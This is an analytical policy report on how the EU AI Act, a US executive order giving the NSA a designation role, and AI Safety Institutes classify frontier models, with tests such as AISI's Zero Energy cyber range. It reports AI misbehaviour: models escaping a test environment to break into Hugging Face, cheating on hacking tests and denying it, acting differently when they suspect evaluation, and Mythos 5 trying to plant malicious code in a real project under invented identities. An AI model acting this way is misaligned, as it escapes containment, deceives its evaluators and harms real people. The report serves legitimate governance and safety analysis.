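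The Commission takes the legally binding decisions. Its AI Office receives notifications, questions developers, evaluates models and prepares the decisions. The AI Board is made up of representatives of the member states. The AI Office must inform the Board before using its investigative powers in response to an alert, but the Board has no vote on whether a model belongs in the class.

The scientific panel sends alerts and advises on classification and evaluation methods. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's rules. The Commission selects up to 60 experts through an open call, for renewable two-year terms. It should appoint between one and three nationals of each EU country, and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if suitable candidates apply. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries.

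During their term, members can't be employed by an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests, including relevant interests of close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The employment rule doesn't exclude former employees of developers. Excluding them would remove many of the people who have seen how companies train and test frontier models.

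The panel is more independent of the industry than of the Commission. The Commission appoints the members and can dismiss those who no longer meet the conditions. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly run the panel's secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest. Members may start work on an alert whenever they like, but the Commission pays only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so work on unrequested alerts is apparently unpaid.

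An alert needs the votes of a majority of all members, which is 31 on a panel of 60. To request confidential information from a developer, the panel's rapporteur (the member leading the task) needs the support of a third of the members, or 20 of the 60. The AI Office may still refuse the request. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors to that task may see the material, so most members voting on the alert would have to rely on their colleagues' account of the evidence.

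Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to demand documents, evaluate the model, require changes or close the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks don't start until the panel supplies it. The deadline doesn't cover any investigation or designation that follows.

A developer can challenge a designation in the EU's General Court, and appeal from there to the Court of Justice on points of law. A challenge doesn't automatically suspend the designation. EU judges usually give the Commission some discretion on complex technical questions, but they check whether its evidence is accurate and supports the conclusion. In model B's case, they would be more likely to check whether the Commission had addressed the complaint about the practice network than to repeat the test. They have more power over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or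 increase.

### The first months of enforcement

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, just after the Commission published its guidelines on them. The Commission opened its call for experts to join the scientific panel in June 2025 but did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who had commented on the Bletchley Declaration, as chair, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

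The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Refusing a request for information is itself punishable, and the powers apply wherever a developer is headquartered.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in their dealings with the regulator, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. The AI Office must therefore already have had a working list of these developers, presumably based largely on notifications. More than 30 developers received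 requests, according to a Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), but the Commission did not publish all their names.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published the list yet. By early December, no qualified alert, ruling on a developer's objection or court case over classification had become public either, though developers may have raised objections privately.

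The Commission has focused on accidents rather than classification. During the summer, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

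On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss of control. It then contributed questions when the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that on 23 November the members were still working out the scope of their first projects, including evaluations and cyber risk. So far the panel has helped the AI Office question developers whose models are almost certainly already in the class, which is useful but doesn't test the designation procedure.

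### Wide discretion, slow decisions and few inspectors

Critics can point out that a developer below the threshold can't reliably predict how the Commission will use its designation power. Annex XIII gives no weights for its criteria, so two careful officials could disagree about model B. Defenders can answer that the Commission must give reasons, that judges can review them, and that a fixed rule would miss B altogether. Those are good answers to the charge that the power is arbitrary, but they don't help a start-up plan its next model. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty without changing the law by explaining how it would treat a model with a single dangerous skill.

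Speed is a more serious problem. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, which has no deadline for ruling on an objection, designating a model or completing a reassessment. Access can also be slow. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) describes a delay in September 2026. If the Commission took three months to get access to a model and another three to evaluate it, the developer could already be selling its successor by the time the Commission designated it.

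In the Commission's defence, the AI Office sent its first requests barely three weeks after gaining its powers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue AI, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). She may be right about the legal powers, but four months of information requests are too little evidence to judge whether officials can use them in time. MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* lists procedural rules for general-purpose models among the Commission's priorities for 2026, and these could add some of the missing deadlines.

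The AI Office also needs people who can check what developers tell it. In November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, publishes the newsletter.

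The AI Office has made some progress on this by appointing a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, inviting bids from outside contractors for technical work on AI safety, and opening channels for whistleblowers, complaints and companies that build on other firms' models. An employee who knows that a developer undercounted its compute can report it to the AI Office, which can then demand the records. The 60 scientists bring valuable expertise, but they serve part-time and can't replace permanent staff who audit training records and run tests.

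The Act may also fail to cover some models that a developer never releases. The Huxiu commentary notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The duties therefore may not have covered the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, which were still in testing. The Commission reads "the market" fairly broadly, counting internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others in the EU or that affects the rights of people there. A model that only helps its developer's engineers build the next model might still fall outside the Act, whereas California's law would cover it once its training exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

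Finally, critics say the 10^25 FLOP threshold is too low, since it now covers many models far behind the leaders. The Commission would reply that the threshold creates only a presumption, which developers can rebut. The developer of model C, the invented model with high compute but mediocre results, would have a strong case for rebutting it.

But the Act allows such objections only "exceptionally", and as the best models improve, more developers above the threshold could make the same argument. The Commission would spend much of its time removing unremarkable models from the class if it accepted every objection. Rejecting most would impose duties meant for the most advanced models on developers whose models are well behind.

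## Designation by a security agency: covered frontier models in the United States

The US federal government also has a class of frontier models, but almost everything about it is secret. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, President Trump gave the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, the main role in deciding which models belong to it. A model qualifies as a "covered frontier model" based on its hacking ability, regardless of its training compute. The government has not published the required level of ability, and by early December 2026 it had not publicly named any covered model.

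### What the order requires

The order was a response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can find thousands of unknown security holes in widely used software. Anthropic delayed its release and gave about 150 organisations a preview so they could start fixing the holes. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, an earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days with such models. Trump rejected that draft hours before the planned signing, and the final version gives it 30 days.

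Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three agencies 60 days to set up the scheme. They were the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks. They had to build a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold for designation. They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

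- ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure

The order doesn't make entirely clear what the NSA director decides. After describing the benchmark and the threshold, it leaves "such a determination" to the director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others in the Department of War. Grammatically, the phrase refers to determining the threshold. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in its WSGR Data Advisor, takes it to cover decisions about individual models as well, and so does the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based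 Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The drafters probably meant this, because otherwise they left decisions about individual models to "the Federal Government" in general.

Section 3(c) limits what the label can do by providing that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump gave up less with this clause than it may seem. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that a president could not lawfully create a compulsory licence without a specific statute, and that the order invokes none.

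Under Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't sue under it. The developer might try to sue under general administrative law, but courts usually review only decisions with legal consequences, and the government could argue that the designation has none because it imposes no duties.

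### Where the civilian testers stand

The order does not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. It mentions NIST, the civilian standards agency that houses CAISI, once. The three lead agencies must consult the Secretary of Commerce, through NIST's director, when they design the benchmark and the framework. But NIST is not on the list of those the NSA director consults about the determination, so it has no guaranteed say in the result.

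The NSA may still use the centre's work, since the order allows coordination with other agencies "as appropriate". Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said on 1 October that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, was collaborating on evaluating and testing models (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). He did not say whether the centre's results counted towards designation.

About a week after Trump signed the order, news reports said that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, attributes the claim to another outlet's unnamed sources. CAISI has since published assessments of two Z.ai models, but these are less capable than the leading models, so an instruction limited to leading models would be consistent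 with both the news reports and what CAISI has published. If CAISI did receive such an instruction, the government shut off its only public source of measurements on the best American models just as it was making the classification process secret.

The order divides up the five jobs involved in deciding which models count as frontier as follows:

| Job | Who does it | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
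| Set the criterion | NSA director, after consulting named officials | That it concerns "advanced cyber capabilities" |
| Produce evidence | Treasury, NSA and CISA, using a classified benchmark | Nothing; developers see assessments "as appropriate" |
| Apply the criterion to a named model | NSA director, on the usual reading | No published designation |
| Hear objections | Nobody named | No procedure |
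| Update the criterion | The three agencies, which must "maintain" the benchmark | No timetable |

### The framework of August 2026

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but did not publish it. The next day it went through the text with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed on that meeting.

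Sources told Axios, for *Inside Trump's AI framework*, that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. Various administration officials, rather than a single office, review each model. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to mean that even the developer's own staff may have to stop using the model. If so, the framework would limit internal use, which the state laws do not.

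Under the order, any AI model can qualify if it is good enough at hacking. The reported framework's definition is narrower because it covers only closed, state-of-the-art models, but it may also be broader, since "national security risks" could include dangers other than hacking.

Suppose the developer of model B, the small invented model that hacks as well as the leading models, keeps its weights private and wants to give trusted partners access on 1 March 2027. The developer can ask this winter whether B qualifies, but the order sets no deadline for an answer. B would probably score well on the NSA's benchmark, but it is 15 months behind on general benchmarks, so an official would have to decide whether hacking ability alone makes it state-of-the-art. If B qualifies, government access could begin on 30 January.

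The partners would get the model on 1 March, and the order doesn't specify when anyone else would. Just Security criticises press accounts of a 30-day review before *public* release, because the order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners. The developer and the government could agree to delay wider release indefinitely. If the developer instead published B's weights, the framework would not cover the model, even though it would be just as good at hacking and anyone could download it.

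### Use since June

The government began restricting frontier models before the framework existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export-control arm ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that another company had apparently warned officials about a loophole in the models' safeguards. All public access ended, for 19 days according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

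Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Anthropic, and OpenAI agreed to a request. Neither case is publicly known to have been a designation under the order, and the NSA's benchmark was not due until August.

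The closest thing to public evidence of a designation comes from a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists the defendants as the White House cyber and science offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The two sides had reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

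Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of withheld records that the government had to supply. One entry is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI laboratories, sent between 25 June and 17 September, about which trusted partners could have early access to "a covered model". The index does not name the model or models. The first message was sent the day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, so GPT-5.6 may be one of the models.

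This suggests that officials have treated at least one model as covered, starting more than a month before they finished the framework. It does not prove that the NSA director made a formal designation, because officials wrote the index in October and may have applied the term in hindsight. A signed designation in the NSA's files would probably not have appeared in the index, because the NSA was not a defendant and Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to the framework's text, the trusted partners, the legal authority and the terms of a related clearinghouse for software flaws.

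### The case for a security agency

An intelligence agency knows things about hacking that a civilian tester may not. The NSA follows what foreign governments' hackers can already do, so it is well placed to judge whether a model would add much to their abilities. It can also build tests around unpublished security holes, so that a model can't have memorised the answers and a developer can't train for them. Scale AI keeps its DualChem chemistry questions private for much the same reason.

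The benchmark also measures a dangerous skill directly. A hacking test would probably catch model B, which a law based on training compute would miss. De Mooy, a critic of the secrecy, accepts that pre-release review is reasonable in principle, since governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades.

Another advantage is speed. The agencies had a framework within 60 days, while the European Commission had announced no designations four months after gaining its enforcement powers. A short review also burdens developers less. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, called the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because laboratories could take part without delaying their releases. But the agencies were fast partly because they skipped public consultation and set up no way to object. Outsiders also cannot tell how quickly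 the agencies reach decisions about individual models.

The argument from expertise also depends on the agencies' current staff. According to the Brennan Center, CISA has lost a third of its workforce and almost every senior career official under this administration. The NSA avoided steep cuts but lost its leadership in what the center calls a politically motivated purge.

### Secret test, secret threshold

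The government could publish the threshold and still keep the test secret. De Mooy compares the order with export controls on encryption and computer hardware. For decades the government published the key lengths and processor speeds that triggered a review, but classified its methods of assessment. For AI, it might state publicly that a model qualifies if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The NSA could still keep the practice network used in the test secret.

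The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know beforehand whether a model meets the threshold for designation, and that they will have no chance to comment on the criteria, as they usually would on a federal standard. It adds that foreign developers may hesitate to submit a model to an American intelligence agency. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay published by the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the administration itself doesn't seem to know which safety standards would satisfy it.

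In *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, Axios quotes a White House official's response to a question about the secrecy: "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". In October the government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified information. Either the official was speaking loosely or someone later classified at least part of the framework. The government also argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security, and that the names of trusted partners come from developers' confidential customer lists. That confidentiality is a fair reason to protect the names, but it doesn't explain why the government can't publish the criteria for choosing partners. No court ruling on these arguments has become public.

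A developer can do little to challenge a result. It may not see the assessment, and Wilson Sonsini notes that the order defines no standard and sets no timetable. In the EU, a developer can demand reasons, ask for reassessment after six months and go to court. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, while the agencies keep the final decision. This would take time and money, but it would allow an outside check without making the test public.

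### How voluntary the label is

Under the order, the NSA director can designate a model without the developer's consent. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, wrote, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," as quoted by Breaking Defense. In practice, the NSA would usually need the developer's help to test a model before release, so the involuntary label matters most for models already on the market, which the NSA can test as any customer could.

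The order attaches no penalty to the label, but other laws might. Wilson Sonsini considers a covered frontier model "a strong candidate" for export controls. Ropes & Gray expects that widely adopted voluntary rules could become the standard for judging companies that stay out.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration already runs, in effect, a licensing system. Ten days after Trump signed an order ruling out licences, his government forced Anthropic's best models off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI accepted a limited launch that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, also describes a "de facto licensing regime".

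The two episodes are good evidence that a developer takes a risk by refusing a government request. They are weaker evidence about designation, because the government stopped one release and narrowed another without using the designation. If officials can do that through export controls and private requests, the developer of a covered model may not be much worse off than other developers. But the order does not prevent such pressure, and it leaves open what happens if the government still objects when the 30 days end. De Mooy suggests the developer should then be free to release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons.

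The administration denies that it is building a regulator. Cairncross warned on 1 October that when government gets directly involved, it tends to "adjust the dials", which is hard to reverse and would slow innovation. He was arguing against new regulation, but critics could make the same complaint about the administration's June interventions.

### Companies and models left outside

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, and the White House said it was talking to "many more" companies. Companies not invited to the White House's August meeting still didn't know what the framework contained, and Nolan reports that smaller developers fear customers will prefer "government-approved" models from the large firms. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked in September for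 the framework to be published. If the covered class is meant for the leading developers, leaving out firms with ordinary models does little harm, but the developer of a model like B has a stronger complaint because it might have a covered model without knowing it.

The review doesn't cover open-weight models, which may help their makers catch up, but some of them told Nolan they didn't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. Excluding open-weight models also leaves out most of the best Chinese models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy defends this choice. He describes the framework as a way to cooperate with developers before release, and says it was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Chinese companies have little reason to seek the American government's approval.

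Officials have considered other tools for those models, including trade restrictions, a public warning against using them, and making American companies that host them liable for security breaches. Hoefer's defence holds for Chinese developers but not for American ones, who could cooperate before publishing their weights as easily as closed developers do. After publication, a review could no longer help. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so a hacking ability that subjects a closed model to 30 days of review may soon be available in an open-weight model that gets none.

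### Dangers other than hacking

The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might pose "national security risks" under the framework, but the order provides no test for that danger. CAISI tests for biological and chemical dangers but has no power to designate models.

A hacking test also doesn't show whether a model will stay under its operators' control. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. A benchmark could have shown that they were able to do this, but not that they would do it without instructions. Cairncross said in response to such worries that engineering work on the problem had since increased "by an order of magnitude".

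The White House has assigned the risk of losing control of AI to a different body. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and has told laboratories to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It could influence designation because the Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, but it has announced no covered models and no change to the threshold.

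## Whether an AI Safety Institute should make the decision

Governments could let an AI Safety Institute, rather than a security agency such as the NSA, decide which models count as frontier. They would first have to settle how much of the decision to hand over.

### Evidence, a recommendation or a ruling

An institute could supply evidence for others to use, as the British and American institutes do now. It could recommend placing a model in the regulated class, and another body would have to accept the recommendation or explain why it didn't. Or it could make a binding designation, which would place legal duties on the developer unless a court blocked it. Each role needs more legal authority, staff and access than the one before.

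| | Evidence | Recommendation | Binding designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | None, if developers cooperate | A statute that makes another body reply, with reasons, by a deadline | A statute that defines the class and gives developers notice, a hearing, reasons and an appeal |
| Staff | People who can build and run tests | Also people who can turn test results into a reasoned opinion | Also lawyers, and decision-makers who did not run the tests |
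| Access | The model before release, preferably with its safeguards reduced | Also rivals' models for comparison, and permission to pass on confidential results | A right to demand the model and its records |

American transport law has long had a version of the recommendation role. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't make safety rules. When it sends the Secretary of Transportation a recommendation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The EU's scientific panel has a weaker version of this power, since the AI Office has two weeks to decide how to respond to its alerts.

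### The argument for letting institutes decide

The case for the binding role rests on three premises:

1. Tests of what a model can do identify dangerous models better than counts of computing power.
2. AI Safety Institutes run the best public tests.
3. Institutes are independent of the developers whose models they test.

Therefore, the argument goes, institutes should decide which models the law covers.

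Some authors support parts of this. Maldonado would have the American centre, CAISI, develop the legal definition. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in 2024 that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) should work within a regulatory system with legal powers to demand access to models and block unsafe releases. Koessler and colleagues, however, would leave the acceptable level of risk to regulators. The Federation of American Scientists' objection to the NSA director's double role would hold equally for an institute that both set and applied the standard.

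Recent hacking tests support the first premise. Irregular, a private evaluation company, ran them in cooperation with OpenAI and reported the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, solved 34. A law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would almost certainly put both models in the same class.

Test scores can be misleading. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks, that all five cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. An evaluator who only counts solved tasks may credit a model with a skill it doesn't have. An institute can also only test models that already exist.

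AISI can reasonably claim to run some of the best public tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes research on more than 30 frontier systems in two years, and it can consult the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's experts on defending networks. But AISI published its first results on Astra about three months after OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the highest danger level on OpenAI's own scale. Other institutes have a weaker claim, including the American centre, which has far less money than AISI and publishes little about the leading American models.

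The premise about independence is partly true. The institutes can publish unwelcome results because taxpayers fund them. Private evaluators often work on the developer's terms. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed part of a risk report by Anthropic in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. An institute can refuse such terms, but it may then be denied access to the model.

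Even if all three premises were true, the argument would need a fourth premise, that the people best at measuring a danger should also decide how much of it the law should tolerate. AISI can measure how often a model breaks into a network, but those measurements can't determine whether the law should cover a model that succeeds once in 12 attempts or only one that succeeds every time. That choice depends on how much the legal duties cost and how much risk the public will accept.

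### The Zero Energy test

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, is an example of an institute's evidence about named models. It gives results from a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into without human help. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI range, which was small and weakly defended and had a deliberately planted way in. AISI then built harder ranges, and the paper's results come from the hardest so far.

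Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Nobody planted a way in, so the models had to find one that the builders had overlooked. The testers gave the models no internet access and turned off their cyber safeguards.

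| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

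Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence about this particular network. If its true success rate were 78%, it would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably higher, as long as the runs were independent.

It is much less certain how the result carries over to other networks. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, so the test didn't show whether the models could avoid detection. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but AISI accepts that they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The next version will test breaking in separately from moving around once inside.

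AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating of the two Astra models as "Critical", the top level in the company's safety framework. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit *zero-days* (security holes unknown to the software's maker) of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. AISI's test is mainly relevant to the second criterion.

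### What a designation would have needed

AISI had no legal power to designate either model. If Parliament had given it that power, the Zero Energy results would have been a good start, but AISI would have needed several other things.

| Needed for a designation | What AISI had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| A criterion and pass mark, set before the test | OpenAI's definition of "Critical" | A definition in law, including how many successes are enough |
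| Evidence that applies beyond one network | One range, with no active defenders and a faulty starting point | Results from other ranges and from a correct starting point |
| Evidence about the model that customers use | A pre-release version without cyber safeguards | Confirmation that the released version has the same abilities, and a rule on whether safeguards matter |
| A comparison with rivals, if the class is for the most capable models | Three OpenAI models | Results from other developers' models |
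| A chance for the developer to object | OpenAI's agreement with the result | A formal hearing before someone who did not build the test |
| Time to decide before release | Tests from 10 to 13 November | More than the four days until OpenAI published its safety report on 17 November |

Whether a model counts as frontier could depend on whether the regulator considers its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator that considered safeguards might leave Astra out of the frontier class, but the European Commission generally ignores them, so Astra would stay in under its approach.

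The standard of proof also matters. While Astra was still in development, OpenAI wrote that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* that by 2 September the company said the model had reached that level. A company can take precautions because it can't rule out a danger, but a judge reviewing a designation would probably expect the institute to show that the danger existed, unless the law said otherwise.

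OpenAI's agreement made this an easy case. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been harder to classify. It failed every attempt, but AISI acknowledges that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, and calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". Failed attempts therefore can't justify leaving a model out of the regulated class, though a successful break-in can justify including it. A law could set in advance how much time and money the testers must spend before a failure counts. Developers would then know how their models would be judged, although an attacker with a larger budget might still succeed where the testers failed.

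### Models that suspect a test

A day after publishing the Zero Energy results, AISI published a finding that makes some of its other evidence harder to interpret. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an *alignment evaluation*, which tests how a model chooses to behave, for example whether it will deceive its operators given the chance. The figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result.

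Other experiments suggest that telling a model about a test can greatly change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, another recent Anthropic model, a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring the model's behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

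Anthropic used tools that read some of a model's internal activity to measure test awareness, and in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

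AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or awareness of being tested. An official would have to settle that question before relying on good behaviour in tests to keep a model out of the regulated class.

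Evaluation awareness affects hacking tests much less. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, even if it suspected a test. A failure is weaker evidence, because a model that suspects a test might deliberately do badly. Evaluation awareness is therefore a small problem for a class defined by hacking ability, such as the American covered frontier models, but a much larger one for a class that depends on whether a model will stay under its operators' control.

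Testers can still use bad behaviour as evidence. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it attacked were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The study recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

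### Whether developers would still share their models

Today, a developer that gives AISI an unreleased model with its safeguards off risks an embarrassing report. If AISI could also designate the model as frontier, the developer would risk new legal duties too, and would have a reason to send the model late, send a weaker version or send nothing.

Voluntary access is already unreliable. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* described one refusal by Anthropic, though the company later let AISI test the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. The refusal followed a serious accident during AISI's testing, so Anthropic may have been more concerned about security than afraid of the results.

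Legislators could make access compulsory, as the EU has done. But the European Commission got access to Anthropic's most powerful model only after three months, according to Euronews, while AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the week before its launch without any legal power to demand access. These are only two cases, but they show that a legal right to access doesn't guarantee getting it quickly. Developers can also provide help that is hard to require by law, such as engineers who know how to get the best performance out of a new model.

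If the institute only recommended which models count as frontier, developers would still have an incentive to withhold models from testing, though probably a weaker one, because they could argue their case to the body that decides. Lawmakers could weaken the incentive further by letting that body presume that an untested model is frontier, so that a developer would gain nothing by refusing testing.

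### Who would check the tester

An institute that ruled on models would sometimes have to rule on complaints about its own tests. One of AISI's tests led to the accident that preceded Anthropic's refusal. In July 2026, AISI gave AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge to approve it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

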